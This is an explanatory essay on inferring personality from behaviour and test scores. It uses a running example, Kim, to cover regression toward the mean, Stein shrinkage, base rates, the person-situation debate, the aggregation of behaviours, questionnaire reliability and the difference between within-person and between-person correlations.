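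Predicted personalities cluster closer to the average than real ones do, and the difference is greater for profiles of several traits. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts each of the Big Five traits with a correlation of .30, and suppose for simplicity that the traits are unrelated. All five predictions would be within 0.6 SD of the average for about 79% of people, but only about 2% of people are actually that close to average on every trait. Customers would probably find such profiles disappointing, and might prefer an app that describes one user as a fearless extravert and the next as an anxious perfectionist. But a model with this accuracy can produce such vivid profiles for most users only if its predictions are more extreme than the evidence justifies. Since predictions usually become less accurate on new people, well-calibrated profiles would in practice be even closer to average.

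Exaggerated predictions can also be less accurate than predicting that everybody is average. Suppose somebody uses each person's conversation score as their predicted extraversion score, so that Kim gets +2. With a correlation of .30, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.18 SD, compared with 1 SD for predicting the average and 0.95 SD for the regressed guess. Copying the score is less accurate than ignoring the phone data whenever the correlation is below .5.

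A prediction near the average is easy to misread as a description of the person. Kim's +0.6 is the middle of a very wide range, so it doesn't mean that Kim is mildly extraverted. Someone whose prediction is exactly 0 may have a very unusual personality that the phone data didn't reveal. If a profile of near-average scores has no margin of error, readers can't tell whether the person is average or the evidence is poor.

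### Shrinking everybody's estimate

Kelley's formula requires the population's average and the test's reliability. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that moving estimates toward a common value makes them more accurate overall, even without knowing these quantities in advance. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) applied the method to the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, to predict how they would bat for the rest of the season.

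The obvious prediction for each player is that player's own average so far. But 45 at-bats involve a great deal of luck. If all 18 players were equally skilled and got a hit 27% of the time, their averages would still vary with an SD of about 6.6 hits per 100 at-bats. The method compares the spread that luck alone would produce with the spread among the actual averages. The more alike these are, the less the differences between players can be due to skill, and the further the method pulls every player's average toward the group's. The fraction of a player's lead or deficit that survives is

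fraction kept = 1 − (k − 3) × luck variance / sum of squared deviations

where k is the number of players and the deviations are the distances of their averages from the group average. When k is large, this is almost exactly Kelley's formula, with the reliability estimated from the players' own results.

Abelson's baseball figures illustrate how strong regression toward the mean can be. On his assumptions, only about an eighth of the variance in batting averages after 45 at-bats is due to skill. If a player has 18 hits in 45 at-bats, a rate of 40 per 100, we should therefore predict a later rate of about 29 per 100. That is much lower than his rate so far, but few players can keep up a rate of 40.

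Efron and Morris also estimated how common an infection was in different places and worked on a problem about a statistical test. In all three applications, their estimates had less than half the average squared error of the obvious ones.

James and Stein's theorem shows that pulling estimates toward their common average lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are, provided there are at least four quantities to estimate and the errors follow a bell curve of known width. The quantities need not even be related. They could include a player's batting skill, the rainfall in a town and the weight of a parcel, in suitable units. The method works because errors make estimates more spread out, on average, than the true values. Pulling the estimates inward corrects some of the excess, and the formula sets the amount of pull by how spread out the estimates are.

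#### Who pays for the lower total

The guarantee covers the total error, not each person's. The table shows who gains and who loses on a questionnaire with a reliability of .80, by giving the typical error that people at different levels would have if they took it many times.

| True score | Typical error of the observed score | Typical error of Kelley's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
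| 60 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Whole population | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Shrinking improves the estimates for the 87% of people whose true scores are within about 13 points of the average, but makes them worse for the other 13%. A person with a true score of 80 would get an average estimate of only 74. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, this could matter a great deal, because the people whose estimates are too low would be those who most need help.

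This is why Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, objects that the reduction in error comes "at a substantial price". In his terms, regressed scores are biased, since a person far from the average will tend to get an estimate that is too close to it, however often the person takes the test. For example, people whose true score is 70 get an average estimate of 66. Observed scores don't have this bias, but people who score 70 have an average true score of 66, so anyone who takes 70 at face value will overestimate most of them.

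Someone who really is exceptional can therefore justly complain that shrinking harms them. But a tester can't identify these people from their scores alone, since only 16% of those who score 70 have a true score above 70. Without more evidence, the tester can't exempt them from shrinking without exempting everyone else who has the same score. An exceptional person can reasonably demand the chance to provide that evidence, through a longer test, a second sitting or a record of past behaviour. A tester can also cap how far shrinking moves any single estimate. This protects people at the extremes but gives up some of the gain in total accuracy.

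In many decisions, shrinking makes no difference. As Brennan notes, if a tester pulls everyone's score toward the same average, their order stays the same, so an employer who hires the ten highest scorers will hire the same ten. Shrinking matters when the cutoff is fixed. An applicant who scored 70 passes a cutoff of 68 on the observed score but fails it on the estimate of 66.

Regression also matters when the tester pulls people's scores toward the averages of different groups. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one belongs to a group with an average of 50 and the other to a group with an average of 60. With a reliability of .80 in both groups, Kelley's formula gives them 66 and 68. Brennan points out that everyone belongs to many groups and so has a different regressed score for each. Choosing which group to use is hard, and many people would think it unfair to use any group here,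 even if doing so lowered the total error.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Now suppose the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a person has a certain disorder. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it does not flag. Neither of these measures of accuracy is the chance that a flagged person has the disorder.

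Suppose a test for a disorder with a base rate of 1% has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disorder and 9,900 do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disorder | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 people the test flags, only 80, or about 7.5%, have the disorder. The test wrongly flags only about a tenth of healthy people, but there are so many healthy people that the false positives far outnumber the true positives. Likewise, Kelley's estimate fell below 70 because more people are near the average than far from it.

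Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. With "|" standing for "given",

P(disorder | flag) = P(flag | disorder) × P(disorder) / P(flag)

which here is .80 × .01 / .107, or about .075.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a person has the disorder are 1 to 99. People with the disorder are eight times as likely to be flagged as people without it (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. The odds become 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%, as before. The factor of 8 measures the strength of the evidence, and the starting odds express the base rate. With the same test, 47% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%, and 89% at a base rate of 50%.

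Researchers may try a new test on equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers, where 89% of its flags are correct. A clinic or employer may then use it on the general public, where the condition is much rarer and only 7.5% of flags are correct, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

#### Reversing a probability

Research reports often give P(behaviour | trait), the chance that someone with a trait shows a behaviour, as in "80% of people with the disorder do this". Someone trying to understand a friend or a job applicant needs P(trait | behaviour), the chance that a person who shows the behaviour has the trait.

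How far apart they are depends on how common the trait and the behaviour are. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(behaviour | trait) gives

P(trait | behaviour) / P(behaviour | trait) = P(trait) / P(behaviour)

In the example, 80% of people with the disorder are flagged, but only 7.5% of flagged people have the disorder, because 10.7% of all people are flagged and only 1% have it. If a behaviour is much more common than a trait, most people who show the behaviour lack the trait, even if everyone with the trait shows it.

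When the trait and the behaviour are equally common, the probability that someone with the behaviour has the trait equals the probability that someone with the trait shows the behaviour, but both may be low. Suppose an employer flags the 5% of people with the most conversation time to find the 5% who are most extraverted. With a correlation of .30 and bell-shaped scores, about 14% of those flagged will be in the top 5% for extraversion. Out of 10,000 people, the employer flags 500, of whom about 70 are among the 500 most extraverted and about 430 are not. The employer also misses about 430 of the most extraverted people.

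A flagged person's 14% chance of being in the top 5% is still nearly three times the base rate of 5%, so the flag is informative. But that person is much more likely to be outside the top 5% than in it.

Changing the cutoff can reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. Mõttus calculates this trade-off for an employer who wants people in the top quarter of job performance and selects applicants by conscientiousness, which correlates .25 with performance.

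| Applicants the employer keeps | Share of those kept who are top performers | Share of all top performers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most conscientious half | 31% | 63% |
| Most conscientious 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Most conscientious 5% | 44% | 9% |

Picking people at random would give 25% top performers. A very strict cutoff raises this to 44%, but also makes the employer reject 91% of the top performers. At every cutoff in the table, most of the people selected are not top performers, so telling one of them "your score shows that you will excel" would be wrong more often than right.

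### Beating the base rate

Meehl and Rosen (1955) wrote *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* for clinicians who used test scores to classify patients and decide on their treatment. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Most published tests could not be judged by this standard because, they wrote, base rates were "virtually never reported".

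The test for the 1% disorder fails their standard. It classifies 8,990 of 10,000 people correctly, or 89.9%, while a clinician who declared everybody healthy without giving the test would be right 99% of the time. The employer looking for the most extraverted 5% has the same problem. Classifying people by the flags is right about 91% of the time, while calling nobody exceptionally extraverted is right 95% of the time.

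Diagnosing everyone the test flags is more accurate than assuming nobody has the disorder only if a flagged person is more likely than not to have it. With this test, that requires a base rate above about 11%. Above about 82%, the test is less accurate than assuming everybody has the disorder. The test's error rates among healthy people and among people with the disorder are the same at every base rate. Rare conditions are very hard to diagnose with a test that is wrong about one healthy person in ten.

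However, counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, and often they are not. Declaring everybody healthy misses all 100 people who need help. The test flags 1,070 of the 10,000 people, including 80 of those 100, and a person it doesn't flag has only about a 0.2% chance of having the disorder. The test could be well worth using if a careful interview comes next, but sending a letter to each flagged person's employer would harm 990 healthy people to identify 80 with the disorder. Meehl and Rosen's standard of counting correct decisions is right for somebody who has to give a final yes or no and considers both kinds of error equally bad.

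#### Dark traits on Twitter

In *Predicting Dark Triad Personality Traits from Twitter Usage and a Linguistic Analysis of Tweets* (2012), Chris Sumner and colleagues compared the profiles and language of 2,927 Twitter users with their questionnaire scores for the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and psychopathy. They found statistically significant relations and drew on algorithms from many outside contributors to predict the traits. They concluded that such models may be unsuitable for judging an individual but could help track whether antisocial traits are becoming more common in a population. They also worried about unregulated use of such analyses to screen people.

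Base rates support that conclusion. Later models that used profile pictures as well as language reached correlations of about .25 with the dark-triad traits. If a model with that correlation flagged the 5% of users it rated highest for psychopathy, about 12% of them would be in the top 5% on the questionnaire. If it flagged the highest 1%, about 4% of them would be in the questionnaire's top 1%. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would be wrong about most of them. Even for the applicants flagged correctly, a high questionnaire score is not a clinical diagnosis.

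Twitter and the methods for analysing text have both changed a lot since 2012. A better model would raise these percentages, but predicting a rarer trait would still require stronger evidence.

### Does the base rate ignore the individual?

People often object to this kind of reasoning on moral grounds, because Kim is an individual and it seems wrong to judge Kim by how common something is among strangers. Clinicians have made a similar complaint about using statistics in place of their own judgement. But Grove and Meehl (1996) found in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formal rules for combining evidence almost always predicted as well as human judgement or better.

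Bayes' rule does take the individual into account, because a flag is evidence about that person and multiplied the odds of the disorder by 8. The base rate dominates the answer only when the individual evidence is weak. If a test had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, a flag would multiply the odds by 990, and a flagged person would have a 91% chance of having the disorder despite the 1% base rate.

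Leaving out the base rate also involves an assumption. Someone who concludes from the flag alone that the disorder is very likely is in effect assuming, without any reason, that half the population has it. That assumption gives a probability of 89%. The mistake would harm the 990 healthy people with a flag, who are as much individuals as anybody else. When a trait is rare and damaging to a person's reputation, taking the base rate into account usually protects the individual.

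The objection is stronger when the base rate counts against someone. Suppose people from a certain neighbourhood miss more loan payments, and a bank turns down a careful resident because of it. The resident may have a grievance even if the probability is well calibrated, particularly if the bank could have checked the resident's own payment record and didn't. The base rate may also come from a group that the person hardly resembles. These are reasons to choose the group carefully, look for better evidence and sometimes keep certain facts out of a decision, but they don't make weak evidence any stronger.

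More evidence about the same person is also the surest way to reduce the influence of the base rate. In the example of the disorder with a 1% base rate, one flag gives a probability of 7.5%. A second flag from an equally good test raises it to 39%, and a third to 84%, provided the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests wrongly flagged the same people because they were shy, the third flag would add very little to the first.

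## How many behaviours it takes to measure a person

Kim's conversation time is a single weak measure. Someone who wants to infer traits from behaviour could collect more measures, such as how often Kim goes to parties, how many people Kim phones and how readily Kim speaks up in meetings. Similarly, exams have many questions because one is a poor test of a student's mathematics. Psychologists argued for more than a decade about whether adding measures solves the problem. It mostly does, but only under a condition that everyday data often don't meet.

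### The dispute over the .30 ceiling

The argument began with Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which suggested the name "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding when they used a personality questionnaire to predict something measured by other means. Behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in another about as poorly. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage and adds that Mischel knew scores on two questionnaires often correlated much more highly. In 1980 the psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the supposed upper limit on the coefficient to .40, which critics of traits still considered low.

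Whether researchers found that people behaved consistently depended on how they measured behaviour. Krahé reports in *Personality and Social Psychology* that ratings by people who knew a person well gave convincing evidence of consistency, while objective tests and laboratory observations gave erratic results. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) suggests that ratings show more consistency because each one already sums up many occasions. When raters judged how angry and defiant a group of delinquents were, their ratings correlated .52 across situations, but a 1936 study of punctuality that recorded single instances found little consistency.

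In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that researchers had missed the consistency because they had observed too little behaviour. *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, explains that more observations help because whatever is consistent about a person accumulates over repeated measurements, while random errors do not. In a series of studies, Epstein found that measures of behaviour, self-reports and other people's ratings correlated above .30 with one another once he had averaged them over enough occasions.

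Diener and Larsen's own study shows how large the effect of averaging can be. For six weeks, 42 students wore alarm watches that went off at two random moments a day, and each time they recorded how they felt and what they were doing. The researchers correlated the students' averages over the first three weeks with their averages over the next three. They then worked backwards from the averages to estimate the correlation between two single occasions.

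| What the students reported | Three-week averages | Single occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .87 | .87 |
| Positive mood | .79 | .48 |
| Being productive | .65 | .10 |
| Being physically active | .58 | .08 |
| Feeling sociable | .34 | .03 |

The single-occasion estimates are probably too high, because they include a correction for measurement error and seem to count each day's two reports as one. Even so, how productive a student felt on one occasion barely predicted how productive the student felt on another, while the three-week average predicted the next three weeks fairly well.

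Averaging did not help everywhere. Students' average sociability while working correlated only .01 with their average sociability during recreation, although each average covered about 28 reports. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 42 students, but it is low for a feeling so close to extraversion. Older people's averages look steadier. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) found that average experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness correlated .93 to .96 from one week to the next.

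Psychologists who stressed situations explained such findings by arguing that a person's averages may stay the same because the person's circumstances do. Someone who works in a call centre, for example, will talk a great deal every month, whatever their personality. Diener and Larsen doubted that this was the whole explanation. Across 32 self-ratings, stability over time correlated .81 with consistency between situations, which they thought constant circumstances could not explain. They also adjusted for any tendency among the students to circle high numbers and for the wish to make a good impression, and the stability of positive mood fell only from .79 to .76.

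Despite the high correlations, personality was no better at explaining what somebody does on one occasion, just as skill remains a poor predictor of a single at-bat in Abelson's baseball example. We might learn from averages over many evenings how sociable Kim usually is, but not whether Kim will enjoy a party tonight.

#### Are situations any stronger?

Critics of traits had assumed that if traits predict behaviour weakly, situations must predict it strongly. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer tested this by converting the results of famous experiments into correlations. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter in Funder's textbook, lists them, leaving the direction aside here:

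| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people were in a hurry | Helping a stranger | .39 |
| The number of bystanders | Helping in an emergency | .38 |
| The size of an incentive | Attitude change | .36 |
| How isolated the victim was | Obeying orders to hurt someone | .42 |
| How close the authority figure was | Obeying orders to hurt someone | .36 |

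Most textbooks present these classic experiments as proof that situations strongly affect behaviour. A later review put the typical effect in social psychology at only .21. So the trait correlations that critics had dismissed as too small were about as large as the best-known effects of situations. The comparison is rough, since an experimenter can make an effect larger by choosing a more extreme situation, but it undermines the idea that a correlation of .30 or .40 is a failure.

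It does nothing to help us judge Kim, though. Two weak predictors are still weak.

Single traits rarely correlate with behaviour above .30 or .40, perhaps because behaviour has several causes. Funder cites an argument by Ahadi and Diener that a correlation of this size is then near the maximum. If eleven unrelated, equally important causes completely determined how much people talk, each would correlate only 1/√11, or .30, with talking.

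By 2009 Funder, one of the main defenders of traits, considered the debate long over and the reality of traits established, though his own textbook still describes the argument as simmering under the surface. Researchers broadly agree that people change their behaviour from one situation to the next but roughly keep their rank. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue, and the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue as well. Researchers also broadly agree that traits predict averages over many occasions much better than they predict single acts. Looking back on his 1968 book, Mischel said its message was that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places.

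### Adding up behaviours

If averages are what traits predict, how many behaviours would we need to observe before we could say something definite about Kim? Suppose we measure k behaviours, express each in SDs and add them up. Each correlates v with the trait, and any two of them correlate c with each other. Then

correlation of the total with the trait = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

The covariance between the total and the trait is k × v, because each behaviour contributes v. The variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)c, because each of the k behaviours has a variance of 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds c. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the formula.

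The number of behaviours needed depends on c, the correlation between any two of them. If two behaviours each correlate .30 with extraversion and have nothing else in common, c is .30 × .30, or .09. If they also share other causes, c is higher. The table compares the best case, where c is .09, with a case where c is .20.

| Number of behaviours | They share only the trait (c = .09) | They share other causes too (c = .20) |
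|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 |
| 5 | .58 | .50 |
| 10 | .71 | .57 |
| 20 | .81 | .61 |
| 43 | .90 | .64 |
| 100 | .95 | .66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .67 |

In the best case, about 43 weak cues together correlate .90 with extraversion, which is far above Mischel's ceiling and as high as the correlation between people's scores on a good questionnaire taken two weeks apart. In the second column, the correlation nearly stops rising after 20 behaviours and never exceeds about .67 (v/√c), however many are added. At that level, people with the same total still differ widely in extraversion, with a spread of 0.74 SD.

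The difference between the two columns comes from a small overlap. With c at .20, two behaviours still have a correlation of about .12 among people who are equally extraverted. Even a leftover correlation of about .02 would be enough to make .90 unreachable. Many things could produce a leftover correlation. A job in sales increases Kim's phone calls, meetings and evenings out, and a new baby reduces all three. If one phone records every behaviour, people who leave their phones at home will look withdrawn on every measure. A model that combines thousands of digital traces from one account has the same problem.

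Repeating the same measurement may add little. Suppose people's conversation times in any two months correlate .80, and one month's time correlates .30 with extraversion. Recording them for years could raise the correlation with extraversion only to .34, because whatever else makes Kim talk a lot in March will probably do so in April. More data help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Epstein himself warned in *The Stability of Behavior* (1980), a follow-up to his 1979 paper, that inappropriate averaging can reduce both reliability and validity.

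The obvious remedy is to combine very different behaviours from different parts of Kim's life. But Asendorpf (2016) argues in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion* that the more varied the behaviours we add up, the more separate causes we mix together, and the harder it is to tell which of them matters. His example is a 1959 study of psychiatric patients, in which the best predictor of relapse was the thickness of a patient's file in inches. A thick file predicts well because it reflects years of assorted problems, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the patient. Adding up 43 behaviours might likewise place Kim accurately among other people but leave us with little idea why Kim behaves that way.

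#### Better behaviours or more predictable people

The formula also assumes that every behaviour is equally informative, which is unlikely. Krahé describes research in which extraversion predicted behaviour better when there was little pressure to act in either an outgoing or a reserved way. How Kim spends a free evening should therefore reveal more than how Kim acts at a funeral, and a few well-chosen behaviours could be as informative as dozens of poorly chosen ones.

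Some people may also be easier to judge than others. In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen asked students how much their friendliness varied from one situation to another. Among those who called themselves consistent, different measures of friendliness correlated .57 on average, compared with .27 among the rest. If this difference were reliable, we could ask Kim the same question and use the answer to decide how far to trust the evidence. But later studies gave mixed results, and a meta-analysis of eight of them found weak support at best.

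In everyday life, people judge somebody's traits from fewer than 43 behaviours. Krahé cites a study of 150 trait words by Rothbart and Park. It found that people need more instances to call somebody honest or kind than to call them cruel or sly, and fewer instances to withdraw a favourable word than an unfavourable one. People may call somebody violent after one attack on a police officer, and may still do so after years without violence. Some single acts may deserve this weight because hardly anyone without the trait would commit them. But how quickly people apply a word depends partly on how flattering it is, which is unrelated to how well the behaviour predicts the trait.

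### Why a questionnaire is stronger evidence

A questionnaire is also a sum of weak indicators. If any two answers on an extraversion scale correlate .25, a single answer correlates only .50 with what the answers jointly measure, but the total becomes reliable with enough questions. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the total's reliability as kc / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of questions and c is the correlation between any two answers.

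The standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − reliability), turns this into a margin for how much one person's score varies between repetitions.

| Questions needed | Reliability | Standard error of measurement | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .70 | 0.55 SD | ±1.1 SD |
| 12 | .80 | 0.45 SD | ±0.9 SD |
| 27 | .90 | 0.32 SD | ±0.6 SD |
| 57 | .95 | 0.22 SD | ±0.4 SD |

Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* set a standard that many testers still use. Tests used for important decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least .90 and preferably .95, while lower reliability is acceptable in research on groups. The table shows why the standard is so strict. Random errors largely cancel out when a researcher averages the scores of 500 people, but an applicant has only one score. Comparing two applicants is harder still because both scores contain error. At a reliability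 of .90, the scores of two people with the same true score will differ by more than 0.9 SD about one time in twenty.

Suppose Kim fills in a questionnaire with a reliability of .90 and again comes out 2 SD above average. The score correlates √.90, or .95, with the true score. Using the formulas for the best guess and the remaining spread, we estimate Kim's true score at about 1.9 SDs of true scores above average, with a 95% interval from +1.3 to +2.5. The interval from the phone recording was −1.3 to +2.5. The new interval excludes introverted and average scores, so we can say with very little risk of being wrong that Kim is more extraverted than most people. The probability that Kim is at least 2 SD above average is only about 37%.

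This certainty concerns only Kim's true score on this questionnaire. It does not establish that the score measures Kim's extraversion, which matters more when somebody measures Kim in another way.

### When Kim and a friend disagree

Mõttus compares how strongly people's scores on a test correlate with their results when they take it again, take a different one, or have somebody else rate them. The last column applies each correlation to Kim, who scored 2 SD above average the first time.

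| Second measurement | Typical correlation | People who land in the same third | 95% range for Kim's second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questionnaire, two weeks later | .90 | 74% | +0.9 to +2.7 |
| Same questionnaire, some years later | .80 | 65% | +0.4 to +2.8 |
| Different questionnaire for the same trait | .70 | 58% | 0.0 to +2.8 |
| Rating by someone who knows the person well | .50 | 49% | −0.7 to +2.7 |

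About one person in four lands in a different third when retested within two weeks, mostly a neighbouring one. Over several years, some of the movement is real change. The .80 figure comes from studies with better assessment methods, and .70 is also common.

The bottom two rows are more troubling. Two questionnaires that measured exactly the same thing with a reliability of .90 would correlate .90. Mõttus's figure for neuroticism questionnaires is .70, so they must differ somewhat in what they measure. Only 44% of people who score in the middle third on one questionnaire also do so on a second.

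A friend's rating agrees even less, and asking Kim more questions won't improve the agreement. All the answers come from Kim, so a flattering or harsh self-image will affect most of them in the same direction, just as a sales job affects many behaviours at once. The answers will agree with each other, and the questionnaire will look reliable. Epstein saw the same weakness in self-reports, although he defended traits. Krahé quotes him as saying that showing people hold consistent beliefs about themselves is "a far cry from demonstrating that the behaviour itself is consistent".

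Suppose Kim's own answers put Kim in the top third for extraversion and a close friend's answers put Kim in the middle. These results don't contradict each other if a true score is the average over repetitions of one procedure. Kim's self-report and the friend's report then have different true scores, and both may be quite precise.

When two people disagree about how extraverted Kim is, most people would say that one of them must have got a fact about Kim wrong. That makes sense if extraversion is something inside Kim that causes both the behaviour and the ratings. The two reports are then imperfect measures of the same thing, and what they have in common is the best evidence of it.

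A trait might instead be a summary of behaviour, with no single cause behind it. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, in *Composites Can Be Causal Too* (2016), compare such a trait to the number of people on a train. That number is just the men plus the women, yet it determines how long it takes to find a seat. If extraversion is a total of this kind, Kim and the friend could in principle settle their disagreement by counting, once they agreed on what to count. The friend has seen Kim at parties but never at work, while Kim knows how many invitations Kim wanted to refuse. The psychologist Jerome Kagan suspected that different sources of evidence may reveal several qualities rather than a single core one.

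Averaging ratings from several people can give a better picture of Kim than a single friend's rating. If Kim and the friend are equally good judges and their errors are independent, each rating correlates about .71 with what the two ratings have in common, and their average correlates .82. With five such raters, the figure is .91. As with behaviours, the gain depends on independence, so five colleagues who know Kim from the same office and talk about Kim over lunch count for far fewer than five independent raters.

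Better measurement of the trait also makes its links with behaviour look stronger. If conversation time correlates .30 with self-rated extraversion, and self-ratings correlate .71 with the trait, the correlation with the trait itself could be .30/.71, or about .42. Mõttus accepts this adjustment when the error is in the variable being predicted, but he points out that it does not always help, because it is still uncertain where each individual stands. For Kim, the adjustment would raise the best guess from the phone recording from 0.6 to about 0.85 SD above average. The interval would run from −0.9 to +2.6, which still includes many introverts. Narrowing it much further would require asking Kim, and preferably a few of Kim's friends, about Kim's extraversion.

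## Differences between people and processes within a person

Asking whether Kim is more extraverted than most people means comparing Kim with others. But often we want to know about a process within Kim over time, such as whether Kim talks more on cheerful days, or whether a long conversation leaves Kim refreshed or worn out. A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person, even if it is very strong and researchers have measured everything perfectly.

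A correlation across people is a property of the population. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with heritability, the share of the differences in a characteristic that comes from genetic differences. A heritability of 80% for height doesn't mean that genes supply 80% of any one person's height. If an epidemic killed everyone except one person, the survivor would be as tall as before, but height would no longer have a heritability because there would be no differences between people. The correlation of .30 between conversation time and extraversion would disappear for the same reason. Researchers could still calculate a different kind of correlation for Kim alone by recording Kim on many days and comparing the days.

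### Three people over three days

The table gives made-up records for Kim and two other people. Each entry shows the hours the person spent in conversation that day, followed by their energy that evening on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 5 h, energy 8 | 6 h, energy 7 | 7 h, energy 6 | 6 h, energy 7 |
| Ana | 4 h, energy 5 | 5 h, energy 4 | 3 h, energy 6 | 4 h, energy 5 |
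| Ben | 3 h, energy 2 | 1 h, energy 4 | 2 h, energy 3 | 2 h, energy 3 |

The people who talk more on average also have more energy on average. Kim has the highest average on both and Ben the lowest, and the correlation across the three pairs of averages is 1. A researcher who surveyed all three on a single day would also find a positive correlation, of 1.00 on Monday and .65 on Tuesday or Wednesday. But for each of them, every extra hour of conversation goes with one point less energy, so the correlation within each person is −1. This could be because energetic people seek out more company and talking tires everybody.

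This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here each subgroup consists of one person's days. The hypothetical coffee drinkers whom coffee made more neurotic were another case, and typing is a more familiar one. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they are more skilled, but a typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

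Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, trace such reversals to the choice of which average to subtract when calculating the deviations that go into a correlation. On Monday Kim talked for 5 hours, 1 hour above the group's average of 4 but 1 hour below Kim's own average of 6. Kim's deviation from the group's average is the sum of Kim's usual difference from the group (2 hours more) and Monday's difference from Kim's own average (1 hour less).

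A correlation across people therefore mixes lasting differences between people with their passing ups and downs. If the same share s of the variance in both variables comes from lasting differences, then

correlation over all records = s × correlation between people's averages + (1 − s) × correlation within people

In the example, s is .8, so the correlation across all nine records is .8 × 1 + .2 × (−1) = .60. Someone who knows only the .60 cannot infer the −1.

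The correlation of .30 for conversation time came from monthly totals, which remove most day-to-day variation. This brings s closer to 1, but it also discards the information we would need to learn how Kim's good and bad days differ.

### Two meanings of the ecological fallacy

People often call the mistake of applying group results to individuals the ecological fallacy. They usually trace the idea to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, although Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, finds it in a 1939 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Robinson studied correlations between group averages. Foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, yet American states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

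Each data point in the correlation between conversation time and extraversion is a person, so the correlation isn't ecological in Robinson's sense. A sociologist would call it an individual-level correlation, the kind that can't be inferred from a correlation between states. Psychologists have since extended the term "ecological" to inferences from differences between people to processes within a person. One example in Hamaker and Hoekstra's *Ecological fallacy* (2025) is a survey in which 40% of students feel stressed on a given day. This doesn't mean that each student is stressed 40% of the time, since some may be stressed constantly and others hardly ever.

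The psychologist Jaan Valsiner observed that researchers shift in their wording from describing differences between people to describing processes within a person. In one paper, adolescents who argued a lot with their mothers tended to spend more time with their fathers. To explain this, the researchers switched to the singular and suggested that the father served as an emotional reserve when the relationship with the mother was stressful. That explanation is about what happens within one family over time, but their data compared different families.

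### Ergodicity and Molenaar's argument

Statistics for a population and for a single person generally agree when the process behind them is ergodic. This means that studying very many people at one moment gives the same averages, variances and correlations as studying one person at very many moments. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives two conditions for this. The process must be homogeneous, meaning that every person has the same average, variance and correlations, and stationary, meaning that these do not change over time.

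These conditions are very strict. Kim, Ana and Ben all react to conversation in the same way, but they are not homogeneous, because their averages differ. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if a fifth of the population scored above a certain IQ, ergodicity would require every person to score above it a fifth of the time. Ergodicity fails wherever people differ in a lasting way, as they do on any trait, so no trait can be ergodic.

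The psychologist Peter Molenaar attacked his field's methods on these grounds in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the individual case.

1. Psychologists want to explain how people think, feel and act, and these processes unfold over time within each person.
2. Psychologists mostly study them by comparing many people at one moment or a few.
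3. Results from comparing people carry over to a process within a person only if the process is ergodic.
4. Psychological processes are almost never ergodic, because people differ from one another and change.
5. Comparisons between people are therefore no substitute for studying individuals over time.

Hamaker and Schuurman quote Molenaar as concluding that existing methods are "incomplete" because they lack "the scientific study of the individual". This is milder than calling research on differences between people worthless.

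Simulations support his view that the two levels can differ. In 1997 he and two colleagues simulated people whose behaviour fluctuated because of different numbers of underlying factors, from one to four. Borsboom and colleagues report that one factor was enough to describe the differences between the simulated people. That result did not reveal how varied the individuals were. Hunter, Fisher and Geier constructed further examples in *What ergodicity means for you* (2024), in which processes within people were independent of the differences between them.

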